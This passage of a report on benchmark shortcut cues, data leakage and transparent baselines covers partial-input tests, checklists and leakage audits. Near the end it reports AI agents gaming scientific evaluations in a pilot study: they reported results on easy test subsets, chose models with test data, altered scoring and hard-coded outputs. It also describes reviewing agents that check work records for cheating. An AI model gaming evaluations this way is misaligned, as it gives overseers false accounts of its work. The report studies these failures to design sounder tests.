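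If the baseline is a language model, it may beat chance by reasoning well. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from three benchmarks. GPT-5 was right on 55.7% of the ARC science questions. The researchers sorted 180 written explanations from three of the models by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the missing question.

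When a model guessed an ARC question from the options alone and then chose the correct option, its guess had the same meaning as the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, although these explanations passed three consistency checks. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training. Still, the results show that a high options-only score does not prove that a benchmark is faulty.

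### Should a single word predict the answer?

Some simple features are real evidence, and researchers disagree about whether a test of language understanding should allow them. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the label:

p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels), for every feature xᵢ and every label y

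One example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It appears mostly in favourable reviews, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader considers the context. A model that relies on the word alone has learned only how reviewers usually use it.

To find words that break the rule, they compare p̂, the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label, with the share p₀ expected if the word is uninformative:

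z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, and p₀ is 1/3 because SNLI has three labels. After correction for testing 28,000 words, a word breaks the rule if its z exceeds about 5. For a word that occurs 100 times, this happens when more than about 57% of its occurrences have the same label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, the threshold is about 36%. In a large dataset, even words such as "for" and "to" can break the rule.

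Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the imbalance between labels. Suppose a word would appear equally often with each of two labels, but writers discard a fraction r of the examples that pair it with one of them. The other label's share of the remaining examples with that word is 1 / (2 − r). If r is 20%, the share is about 56% instead of 50%, however many examples they write.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this rule treats different kinds of correlation alike. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict a favourable review. But changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein argues that the worrying cues are those like "pizza", which predict the label but can be changed without affecting it. Such cues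 are also more likely to stop predicting the label in other data, since other reviewers may dislike pizza but are unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism.

The reverse can happen too. A word can carry no information by itself even though the label depends on it. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a dataset of four phrases that illustrates this:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
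|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the dataset satisfies Gardner and colleagues' rule. Yet replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the label every time. A model can also get all four phrases right by memorising word pairs, and then wrongly label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that balancing single words is not enough. But if designers also balance every combination of words, a model has nothing left to learn from the dataset.

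*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) agrees with Eisenstein and argues that in language tasks, the label partly depends on most of the features that researchers call spurious.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews. They object to it in a test of understanding. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly notes that the background of a bird photograph becomes relevant if the task is to classify birds by habitat.

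The expected score for a level alarm is not always chance. A word-count classifier should beat chance on film reviews, but not on SNLI hypotheses without their premises, because the SNLI label describes how the premise and hypothesis are related. Negation in TruthfulQA falls between these cases, since denying a misconception is often the natural way to answer truthfully. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are spurious always requires knowledge of the task.

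### Testing whether a model uses the cue

A baseline that exploits a clear flaw in the data still raises a false alarm about a model that ignores that flaw. To find out whether a model relies on it, researchers have to change the inputs and see how the model responds. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, so the model's answer should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes a small change that reverses the correct answer, so the model's answer should change too.

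In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran a sensitivity test on SNLI. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had got right, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise had her walking the ox in a green field, and in the new one she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara.

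On the rewritten examples, a model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer, which was now wrong. A RoBERTa model (a neural language model similar to BERT) trained on full pairs averaged 73% accuracy on 300 rewritten examples, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. It averaged about 75% on 300 examples from a related dataset. The model therefore used the premise most of the time, but not consistently. When the correct label changed from neutral to entailment, it was right only 42% of the time.

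The drop from 91% to 73% could mean that the model partly relied on cues in the hypothesis, or that the rewritten examples were harder. Gardner and colleagues found some support for the first explanation when they gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time. The probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most strongly associated with that label than for the words least associated with it. But single words are unnatural inputs, so the model may treat them differently in full sentences.

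Rewriting examples by hand is slow. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated a similar test by replacing the premise with one from a random other example. Two unrelated sentences should get the label "neutral", so the researchers took the cases where the model had originally given another label and counted how often its answer changed:

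attentiveness = answers that changed / answers that were not originally neutral

On MultiNLI, the successor to SNLI, the best hypothesis-only model was right 62% of the time, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label. Models trained on full pairs changed only 47% to 82% of their answers when the premise was replaced, so many of them often ignored it. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models beat the simplest baseline by even more, 32 to 71 points, yet models trained on the full input changed more than 95% of their answers when the passage was replaced. So the strength of the cue in the data was a poor guide to whether models relied on it.

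A model can pass this test merely by checking whether two sentences share words, since random pairs do not. The test also works only if random pairs are unrelated. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because "neutral" was correct for only 70% of the 50 random pairs they checked. Many SNLI captions describe a man or a woman, and readers tend to assume that both sentences in a pair are about the same person.

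Testing a classifier on items where the cue and the truth disagree shows more directly whether it relies on the cue, and the transparent baseline provides a reference point. On the 131 TruthfulQA-style pairs with reversed cues, the six-feature classifier of Namjoo and colleagues chose the false answer every time. After the same training, the nine classifiers built on language models' internal representations chose the true answer in 27% to 63% of the pairs. Most did worse than chance, but none followed the surface cues completely.

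### Reading weights when features overlap

A transparent baseline's weights are supposed to reveal which cue it found, but they can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose a model of hypertension has two inputs, the number of blood-pressure drugs a doctor prescribed (x₁) and the number a pharmacy dispensed (x₂). If the two numbers are equal for every patient, the following rules make identical predictions:

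2x₁ + 0x₂ = 1x₁ + 1x₂ = 5x₁ − 3x₂

A reader would conclude from the first rule that dispensing does not matter, and from the last that it protects against hypertension. The data cannot distinguish between them. Software that penalises the sum of the squared weights, as many programs do, will produce the middle rule. Each column then seems half as important as it would alone, so a leak spread over several similar columns is easy to overlook.

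The problem remains when the columns are only similar. In linear regression, a correlation of r between two features multiplies the variance of each weight by

1 / (1 − r²)

and logistic regression behaves in roughly the same way. At r = 0.95, the variance is about ten times as large as with uncorrelated features, so the standard error is about three times as large. At r = 0.99, the standard error is about seven times as large. A new sample could easily reverse the sign of a weight. The sum of the two weights is much more stable, because an error in one largely cancels an error in the other.

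Related features can make the baseline's explanation unreliable, but they don't affect its score, so an alarm based on the score still works. Researchers can fit each feature separately, or remove related features together, as Namjoo and colleagues did with the two negation features in TruthfulQA.

### The cost of removing items

Designers often respond to an alarm by deleting the predictable items, which makes the test less precise. If a model's accuracy stays the same, cutting TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 widens the confidence interval for that accuracy by about 29%, and cutting VSI-Bench from 5,130 questions to 2,362 widens it by about 47%.

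Deleting examples also changes what the test covers, as it did for superstitions in TruthfulQA and some questions about direction in VSI-Bench. In an extreme case, it can remove a legitimate feature. Gardner and colleagues warn that filtering SNLI could in effect remove the word "nobody", because nearly every hypothesis containing it is a contradiction. Brown and colleagues add that deletion can create new patterns among the remaining answers. They did not rerun their stress test on the reduced VSI-Bench but recommend doing so before any release.

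Filtering with a language model can also make a test unfair to similar models. Ovcharov kept the exam questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 usually got wrong when it saw only the options. With the questions hidden, ten of the 12 other models chose the same option as Haiku 42% to 53% of the time, whereas unrelated choices would match 25% of the time. These models therefore tended to share Haiku's mistakes on the remaining questions.

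Rewriting the wrong options instead lowered the score without the questions to 16.8%, well below chance. This also leaves a cue, because a model could learn to avoid the option that looks most plausible. But the benefit would be small, since guessing among the other three options would score about 28%.

### When designers optimise for the baseline

Designers who know which baseline will be used to test a dataset can make the dataset pass and still leave other cues in it. The designers of SWAG, an earlier version of HellaSwag, chose wrong answers that a set of simple classifiers, including partial-input ones, failed to identify as wrong. BERT, given the full input, then solved the benchmark easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that such datasets may be only hard enough to defeat the baselines used to build them. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race. The best score on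 SWAG rose from 59% to 86%, and on HellaSwag, which used stronger filters, from 47% to 93%. Some of these gains may reflect better language understanding, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much came from remaining cues.

A comparison of two filters on TruthfulQA is more direct. AFLite removes the items that simple classifiers can predict most easily from a neural network's representation of the text. Namjoo and colleagues used it to reduce TruthfulQA to 476 pairs, the number their own method kept. The six-feature classifier still had an AUC of 0.603 on AFLite's version, compared with 0.528 on theirs. Their method did better because it was designed to lower this AUC.

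Stronger models can find cues that a filter has missed. In November 2026, Ovcharov tested five more models on the filtered exam with the questions hidden. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24 percentage points higher than its choice of answer positions would explain, and GPT-5.4 scored 10.5 points higher. Tests for memorisation gave no evidence that these models were recalling the published exam.

Changing the format can remove the problem. LEXam, another legal benchmark, has options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. These options contain no legal content on their own, and models given only the options scored at chance.

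Designers can also repair an item instead of deleting it. One ARC question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle best demonstrates a reaction that releases heat. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, and its stated reason was that the engine was the only item not found in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, and the model then wrongly chose the glass bottle. This is a single example, but the change removed that cue and kept the question in the test.

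## How could transparent baselines become a routine alarm?

In most leakage cases described so far, researchers compared the complex model with a simple one only after publication, when someone already had doubts. Several groups have proposed ways to make checks for leakage and weak baselines a normal part of research. None specifies how large a gap in performance between a simple and a complex model should trigger an investigation.

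### Checklists for researchers

Kapoor and Narayanan propose the model info sheet, a 21-question form that researchers fill in and publish with their paper. In it, researchers must argue that the test data did not influence training, that every feature is legitimate for the claim, and that the test set comes from the population the claim is about. They can justify related features together, such as a person's whole location history, but they must cover every feature. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, most papers make none of these arguments, though some partly address the first by reporting a score on held-out data.

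Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheets on the four civil war papers with leakage and concluded that the sheets would have detected every type of leakage in them. This was an easy test, because they already knew what the errors were. A researcher who reuses another team's imputed data without knowing how that team imputed it could fill in the sheet honestly and still get it wrong. They accept that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that wrong answers may give reviewers false confidence. They argue that reviewers can challenge a specific claim more easily than a missing one.

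*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a broader checklist of 32 items, which 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on. Three items cover leakage, and another covers measures of uncertainty. Under item 5f, authors explain why their baselines are appropriate. According to the guidance, a baseline may be weak if researchers did not select it with the same methods as the new model. The checklist does not require the baseline to be readable. It is also not strict, since authors and referees decide which items are relevant to a study. The journal version, *REFORMS* (2024), calls the items "recommendations" instead of "reporting standards".

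The proposal by Wolfrath and colleagues comes closest to requiring a transparent baseline. They want every health-care paper to answer four sets of questions, about its baselines, the model's interpretability, the clinical relevance of its metrics and how well the training data represent the patients. When they tuned logistic regressions in their re-analyses, they gave more weight to rare outcomes and allowed squared or cubed features, products of two features and, when there were many features, penalties on large coefficients. They wanted to help doctors decide whether a complex model's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so they do not treat a large performance gap between the complex model and the baseline as a sign of leakage. They accept that simple models are often impractical for images and text.

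Some evidence suggests that checklists change what researchers do. Kapoor and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce the results. After the conference introduced a checklist the next year, the share rose above 75%, even though sharing remained optional. Other changes in the field may have contributed. However, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, which presents a checklist for studies of medical text summarisation, cites a review in which 211 of 216 publications referred to no reporting standard.

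The checklist by Zhu and colleagues for AI agent benchmarks has two items on baseline comparisons. Eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. They did not assess the evaluation reports that AI developers and government institutes publish, and none of the surveys described here examined whether those reports include simple baselines.

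### Measuring how much a leak would matter

*bioLeak*, the package for biomedical data by Selçuk Korkmaz, takes a different approach. The user runs a guarded analysis, which keeps related records together and fits every preprocessing step on the training data alone. The user then runs a second analysis with a suspected or deliberate leak. For each repetition r of cross-validation, the package calculates

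Δᵣ = score(leaky)ᵣ − score(guarded)ᵣ

If both analyses use the same type of model and the same splits, Δ measures the effect of the leak and not the effect of using a more complex model. Δ is therefore a useful follow-up to a gap alarm, which cannot separate the two effects.

In one case study, Korkmaz used the activity of 2,000 genes to predict whether patients with ovarian cancer would survive for three years. The data came from 2,015 samples in 14 studies. What inflated the results can be seen by comparing four analyses, each of which changed one thing from the previous one.

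| Analysis | Split | Gene selection | Leaky columns | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | By study | Best 100 genes | None | 0.610 |
| Without gene selection | By study | None | None | 0.682 |
| With a random split | Random | None | None | 0.717 |
| Leaky | Random | None | Three | 0.810 |

Of the 0.200 gap between the first and last rows, 0.072 came from dropping the gene-selection step, which is a legitimate choice. The random split added 0.035, because the model could use patterns specific to each study, and the leaky columns added 0.093. Someone who compared only the first and last rows might blame leakage for the whole gap. These shares would have been different if Korkmaz had made the changes in another order.

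One of the leaky columns was the outcome with random noise added, but the package's scan of single columns did not flag it. The scan missed it because its AUC was 0.77, and the scan flags only columns that separate the outcomes with an AUC of at least 0.95. A joint test of all the columns did give a warning (p = 0.01, compared with 0.27 for the guarded analysis).

*bioLeak* also tests whether predictions match the labels better than they match shuffled labels. In simulations with no real signal and no leak, a quick version of this test raised a false alarm in 6% to 9% of datasets, depending on their size. With real signal and no leak, it was positive 84% of the time. A positive result therefore means only that the model predicts better than chance, whether because of real signal or a leak. Korkmaz also warns that the package cannot prove the absence of leakage. For example, if a dataset does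 not record which patients belong to the same family, no audit can keep relatives on the same side of the split.

### A procedure for raising and resolving alarms

The procedure below combines ideas from these proposals and the studies described earlier. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Choose the baselines before seeing any results, and write down the score expected from each on a sound test.
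2. Tune the baselines with the same data, methods and effort as the main model.
3. Split the data so that related records stay together, and by date if the model is meant to forecast.
4. Report an interval for each score and for the difference between models.
5. Set thresholds in advance for the gap and for each restricted baseline.
6. If a score crosses a threshold, recheck the baseline's tuning. Then remove suspect inputs, delete duplicates and split the data again, making one change at a time and rescoring both models after each.
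7. Test the models on new data, ideally from another source or a later period.
8. Publish the outcome, whether or not there was an alarm.

Writing down an expected score matters most when a result is exciting. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI Snake Oil, describes a study that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. Earlier research had found hits hard to predict, so the score was a reason to look for an error, and Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage. Their 2023 paper recommends more research into how predictable different outcomes are. If that research established a limit for an outcome, a score above it would be a warning even without a baseline.

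A field could set its gap threshold by collecting sound studies and finding the gap that only 5% of them exceed. For routine clinical tables, the threshold might be about 0.05 in AUC, since careful comparisons on such data show little or no average advantage for complex models. This threshold would still miss many errors, including the typical gain that Roth measured from choosing a model by its test score. For raw images, where large gaps are normal, researchers have to rely on level alarms.

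When an alarm concerns a benchmark, the benchmark's designers may want to remove the predictable questions. They should compare the result with removing the same number at random, as Brown and colleagues did. On MMMU, where Brown and colleagues had found few learnable patterns, they removed the 100 questions whose scores had risen most after training on the rest of the test. One model's advantage from seeing the images grew from 6.7 to 7.5 points. But when they instead removed 100 questions at random, 1,000 times over, the advantage ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the change could easily be chance.

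On VSI-Bench, automatically removing 54% of the questions within each question type raised the advantage to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, compared with about 12.3 for random removal. The hand-written filters raised it to 16.7, so having people study the patterns was worthwhile. Brown and colleagues leave the response to the designers, who may also decide to accept the bias.

Publishing checks that raise no alarm would help set better thresholds. Researchers need to know how often sound studies have a large gap before they can calculate how likely such a gap is to mean leakage, and they can't work that out from reports of alarms alone.

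### Example: a baseline that scores 34%

Suppose a test has 500 questions with four options each. A word-count classifier sees only the options, and in cross-validation it gets 170 questions right, or 34%. Guessing would give 25% on average, with a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 500) ≈ 0.019

The excess of 9 points is about 4.6 standard errors. Guessing would do this well only a few times in a million, so the level alarm goes off. The 95% interval for the baseline's accuracy is roughly 30% to 38%.

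The researchers should check the order of the options before blaming their wording. If the third option is correct in 34% of the questions, always choosing it would give the same score. They should also check whether the questions are related. If each passage has five questions, and results within a passage have a correlation of 0.2, the 500 questions provide about as much information as 278 independent ones. The score is then still clearly above chance, by about 3.5 standard errors.

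Suppose a language model scores 80% on the test, or 400 correct answers. A model can score at least 34% without reading the questions, so readers should compare the 80% with that figure as well as with 25%. But the cue that the baseline found cannot explain most of the score. Even if the model correctly answered all 170 questions that the baseline got right, it also correctly answered 230 of the other 330.

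It is possible to estimate how much this cue could have inflated the score. Some of the baseline's 170 correct answers were lucky guesses. If the cue gives away the answer to a share k of the questions and the baseline guesses on the rest, then

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.34

This gives k = 0.12, or 60 questions. At worst, the model got all 60 right because of the cue and would otherwise have guessed, getting about 15 of them right and 355 right overall, or 71%. At best, it ignored the cue and would still have scored 80% without it.

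The baseline's score does not show that the model used the cue. We also can't subtract 34 from 80 and attribute the remaining 46 points to understanding, because the model may have found other cues in the options that a word count misses. The estimate of at most 9 points covers only the cue that this baseline detected. Comparisons between models also become less certain, because if another model scored 75%, the five-point difference could come entirely from one model using the cue and the other ignoring it.

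The researchers could next run the language model itself without the questions. If it also scored about 34%, there would be little sign of stronger cues. A score of 60% would be more worrying, although the model might have reached it partly by reasoning about the options.

They could also split the model's 80% accuracy by whether the baseline answered each question correctly. Suppose the model gets 153 of the baseline's 170 correct questions right (90%) and 247 of the other 330 (75%). This pattern could appear because the model uses the cue or because the first group's questions are easier. A more direct test is to rewrite the options so that the cue favours a wrong answer, without making the questions harder. If the model still scores about 80%, it was probably not relying on the cue.

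### Costs and false alarms

Routine checks would take little computing time. The random forest that Brown and colleagues used trains in seconds. Their full stress test with a language model took about 36 minutes for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor. The 900-question version of MMMU took 14 minutes. The human work will probably take longer, because someone has to choose sensible baselines, read the weights and trace the cause of each alarm.

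Faster tests can be less accurate. *bioLeak*'s quick test fits the model once and then shuffles the labels, so it gives slightly too many false alarms. Refitting the model after every shuffle keeps the false alarm rate at the intended 5%. For the 9,000 simulated datasets in the package's evaluation, Korkmaz estimated that refitting would have raised the running time from about 75 minutes to more than 100 hours. For a single dataset, the more accurate version is usually fast enough.

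False alarms add up when researchers run many tests. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests on clean data is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 500 four-option questions, this raises the alarm threshold from about 28% for one test to about 30% for 20 tests. The baseline in the example would still exceed the higher threshold. The correction is stricter than necessary when the baselines overlap, as a word-count classifier and a length rule often do.

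A useful alarm threshold requires a baseline score whose excess over chance is both unlikely to be luck and large enough to change how people interpret the results. Statistical significance alone is not enough, because it depends on the size of the test. With 50,000 questions, a baseline score of 25.6% would be about three standard errors above chance, yet the cue would hardly affect any model's score. With 50 questions, a score of 34% would be only 1.5 standard errors above chance, so a cue large enough to matter could go unnoticed.

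### Who should run the check

Researchers are in the best position to check their own data before publication, because outsiders often cannot get it later. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, 93% of whom did not. Referees can ask for a missing baseline, and journals can require one. Princeton University's *REFORMS* page notes that some journals already require similar checklists, though usually for particular disciplines.

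Researchers also have a reason to prefer that no alarm goes off. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that in modelling competitions, an impartial organiser prepares the data and keeps the test set hidden until the end, and they recommend the same arrangement for science where possible. Organisers can still overlook leaks, as they did with the patient ID numbers in the 2008 breast cancer competition, so they need to run baselines too.

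Designers of AI benchmarks should run the check before release, when they can still change the questions. Anyone with a copy of the test can repeat the check, because a baseline that uses only the answer options can be run without access to the language model being evaluated. If the test is private, the organisation that holds it has to run the baseline or let an independent evaluator do so.

### Tasks that no simple model can attempt

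Simple models such as logistic regression cannot book flights or improve scientific software, so a gap alarm has no obvious baseline on such tasks. Do-nothing agents can still serve as a level alarm, and other trivial agents can reveal different faults. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass another 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks by copying the entire database into its reply, because the scoring only checked whether the reply contained certain text. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the language model grading answers marked an empty reply as correct when the right answer was "N/A".

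In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a harder kind of task, in which each agent received a scientific benchmark with its paper, code and data, and tried to improve on the best published model. In a pilot with 12 tasks, agents gamed the evaluation in five. Their methods included reporting results only for an easy part of the test set, using test data to choose a model, changing the scoring and writing the final outputs directly into the code. A trivial agent would reveal few of these problems, because they arise from what a capable agent does.

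The team then built Agent4Sci, a set of 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks, with a stricter procedure. The agent that improves the model sees only training data and, where available, validation data. A second agent runs the finished model on the hidden test set, and a third checks the record of the first agent's work for signs of cheating. Each of the four agents tested had eight H200 processors for 12 hours. On every benchmark, at least one agent improved on the published result. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest average improvement, 10.4%. The reviewing agent flagged no runs.

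Zhong and colleagues had three different agents review half of the runs again, and their verdicts agreed. Reviewing agents from three model families also caught every known case of cheating in the pilot. This is good evidence that the agents can recognise the kinds of cheating that people had already found, but weaker evidence that they can recognise subtler cheating, which both the people and the agents could have missed. The absence of flagged runs may also be due more to the hidden test set than to the review, because the procedure changed both at once.

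An improvement can be easy to misinterpret even when no cheating is involved. When Zhong and colleagues classified the methods of three of the agents, adjusting the training settings was the most common strategy for each, at 44% to 56%. They conclude that the gains came almost entirely from familiar engineering techniques instead of scientific insight. This is another case of a weak baseline, because the published models could be improved without a new idea.

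A tuning-only baseline could measure that room. An automatic search program would receive the published model and the same computing budget as the agent, but could change only settings such as the learning rate. The agent's improvement then has two parts:

agent − published = (tuned − published) + (agent − tuned)

Only the second part could be evidence of more than tuning, and even that needs interpretation. In a task on detecting cones in images of Mars, Claude Opus replaced the published detection model with another standard one, and the score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. A search over settings alone could not have made that change, but one that also tried a fixed list of standard models could have. The search program would have to choose its settings on validation data, as the agent does, or the baseline would have leakage too.

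On one power-grid task, Claude Opus reduced the error by 64.4%, partly by adding the benchmark's own error measure to the training objective and partly by changing training settings. With extra instructions that encouraged research ideas, it reduced the error by 91.0%. This time it recognised that the measure followed from the laws of electrical circuits, so it could train the model without labelled answers, and it used the equations for power flow to refine the predictions. If a baseline that used tuning alone achieved much less, the difference would be evidence that the agent had used knowledge of the subject.

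This comparison would need several runs of both the agent and the search program to show whether the gap between them is larger than the variation between runs. With similar instructions, the Codex agent went from a 4.6% improvement on the same task to a result 12.8% worse than the published one, and Zhong and colleagues caution that long runs vary. Someone would still need to read the records to find out whether the agent had a new idea, chose a better standard model or exploited a fault in the test.
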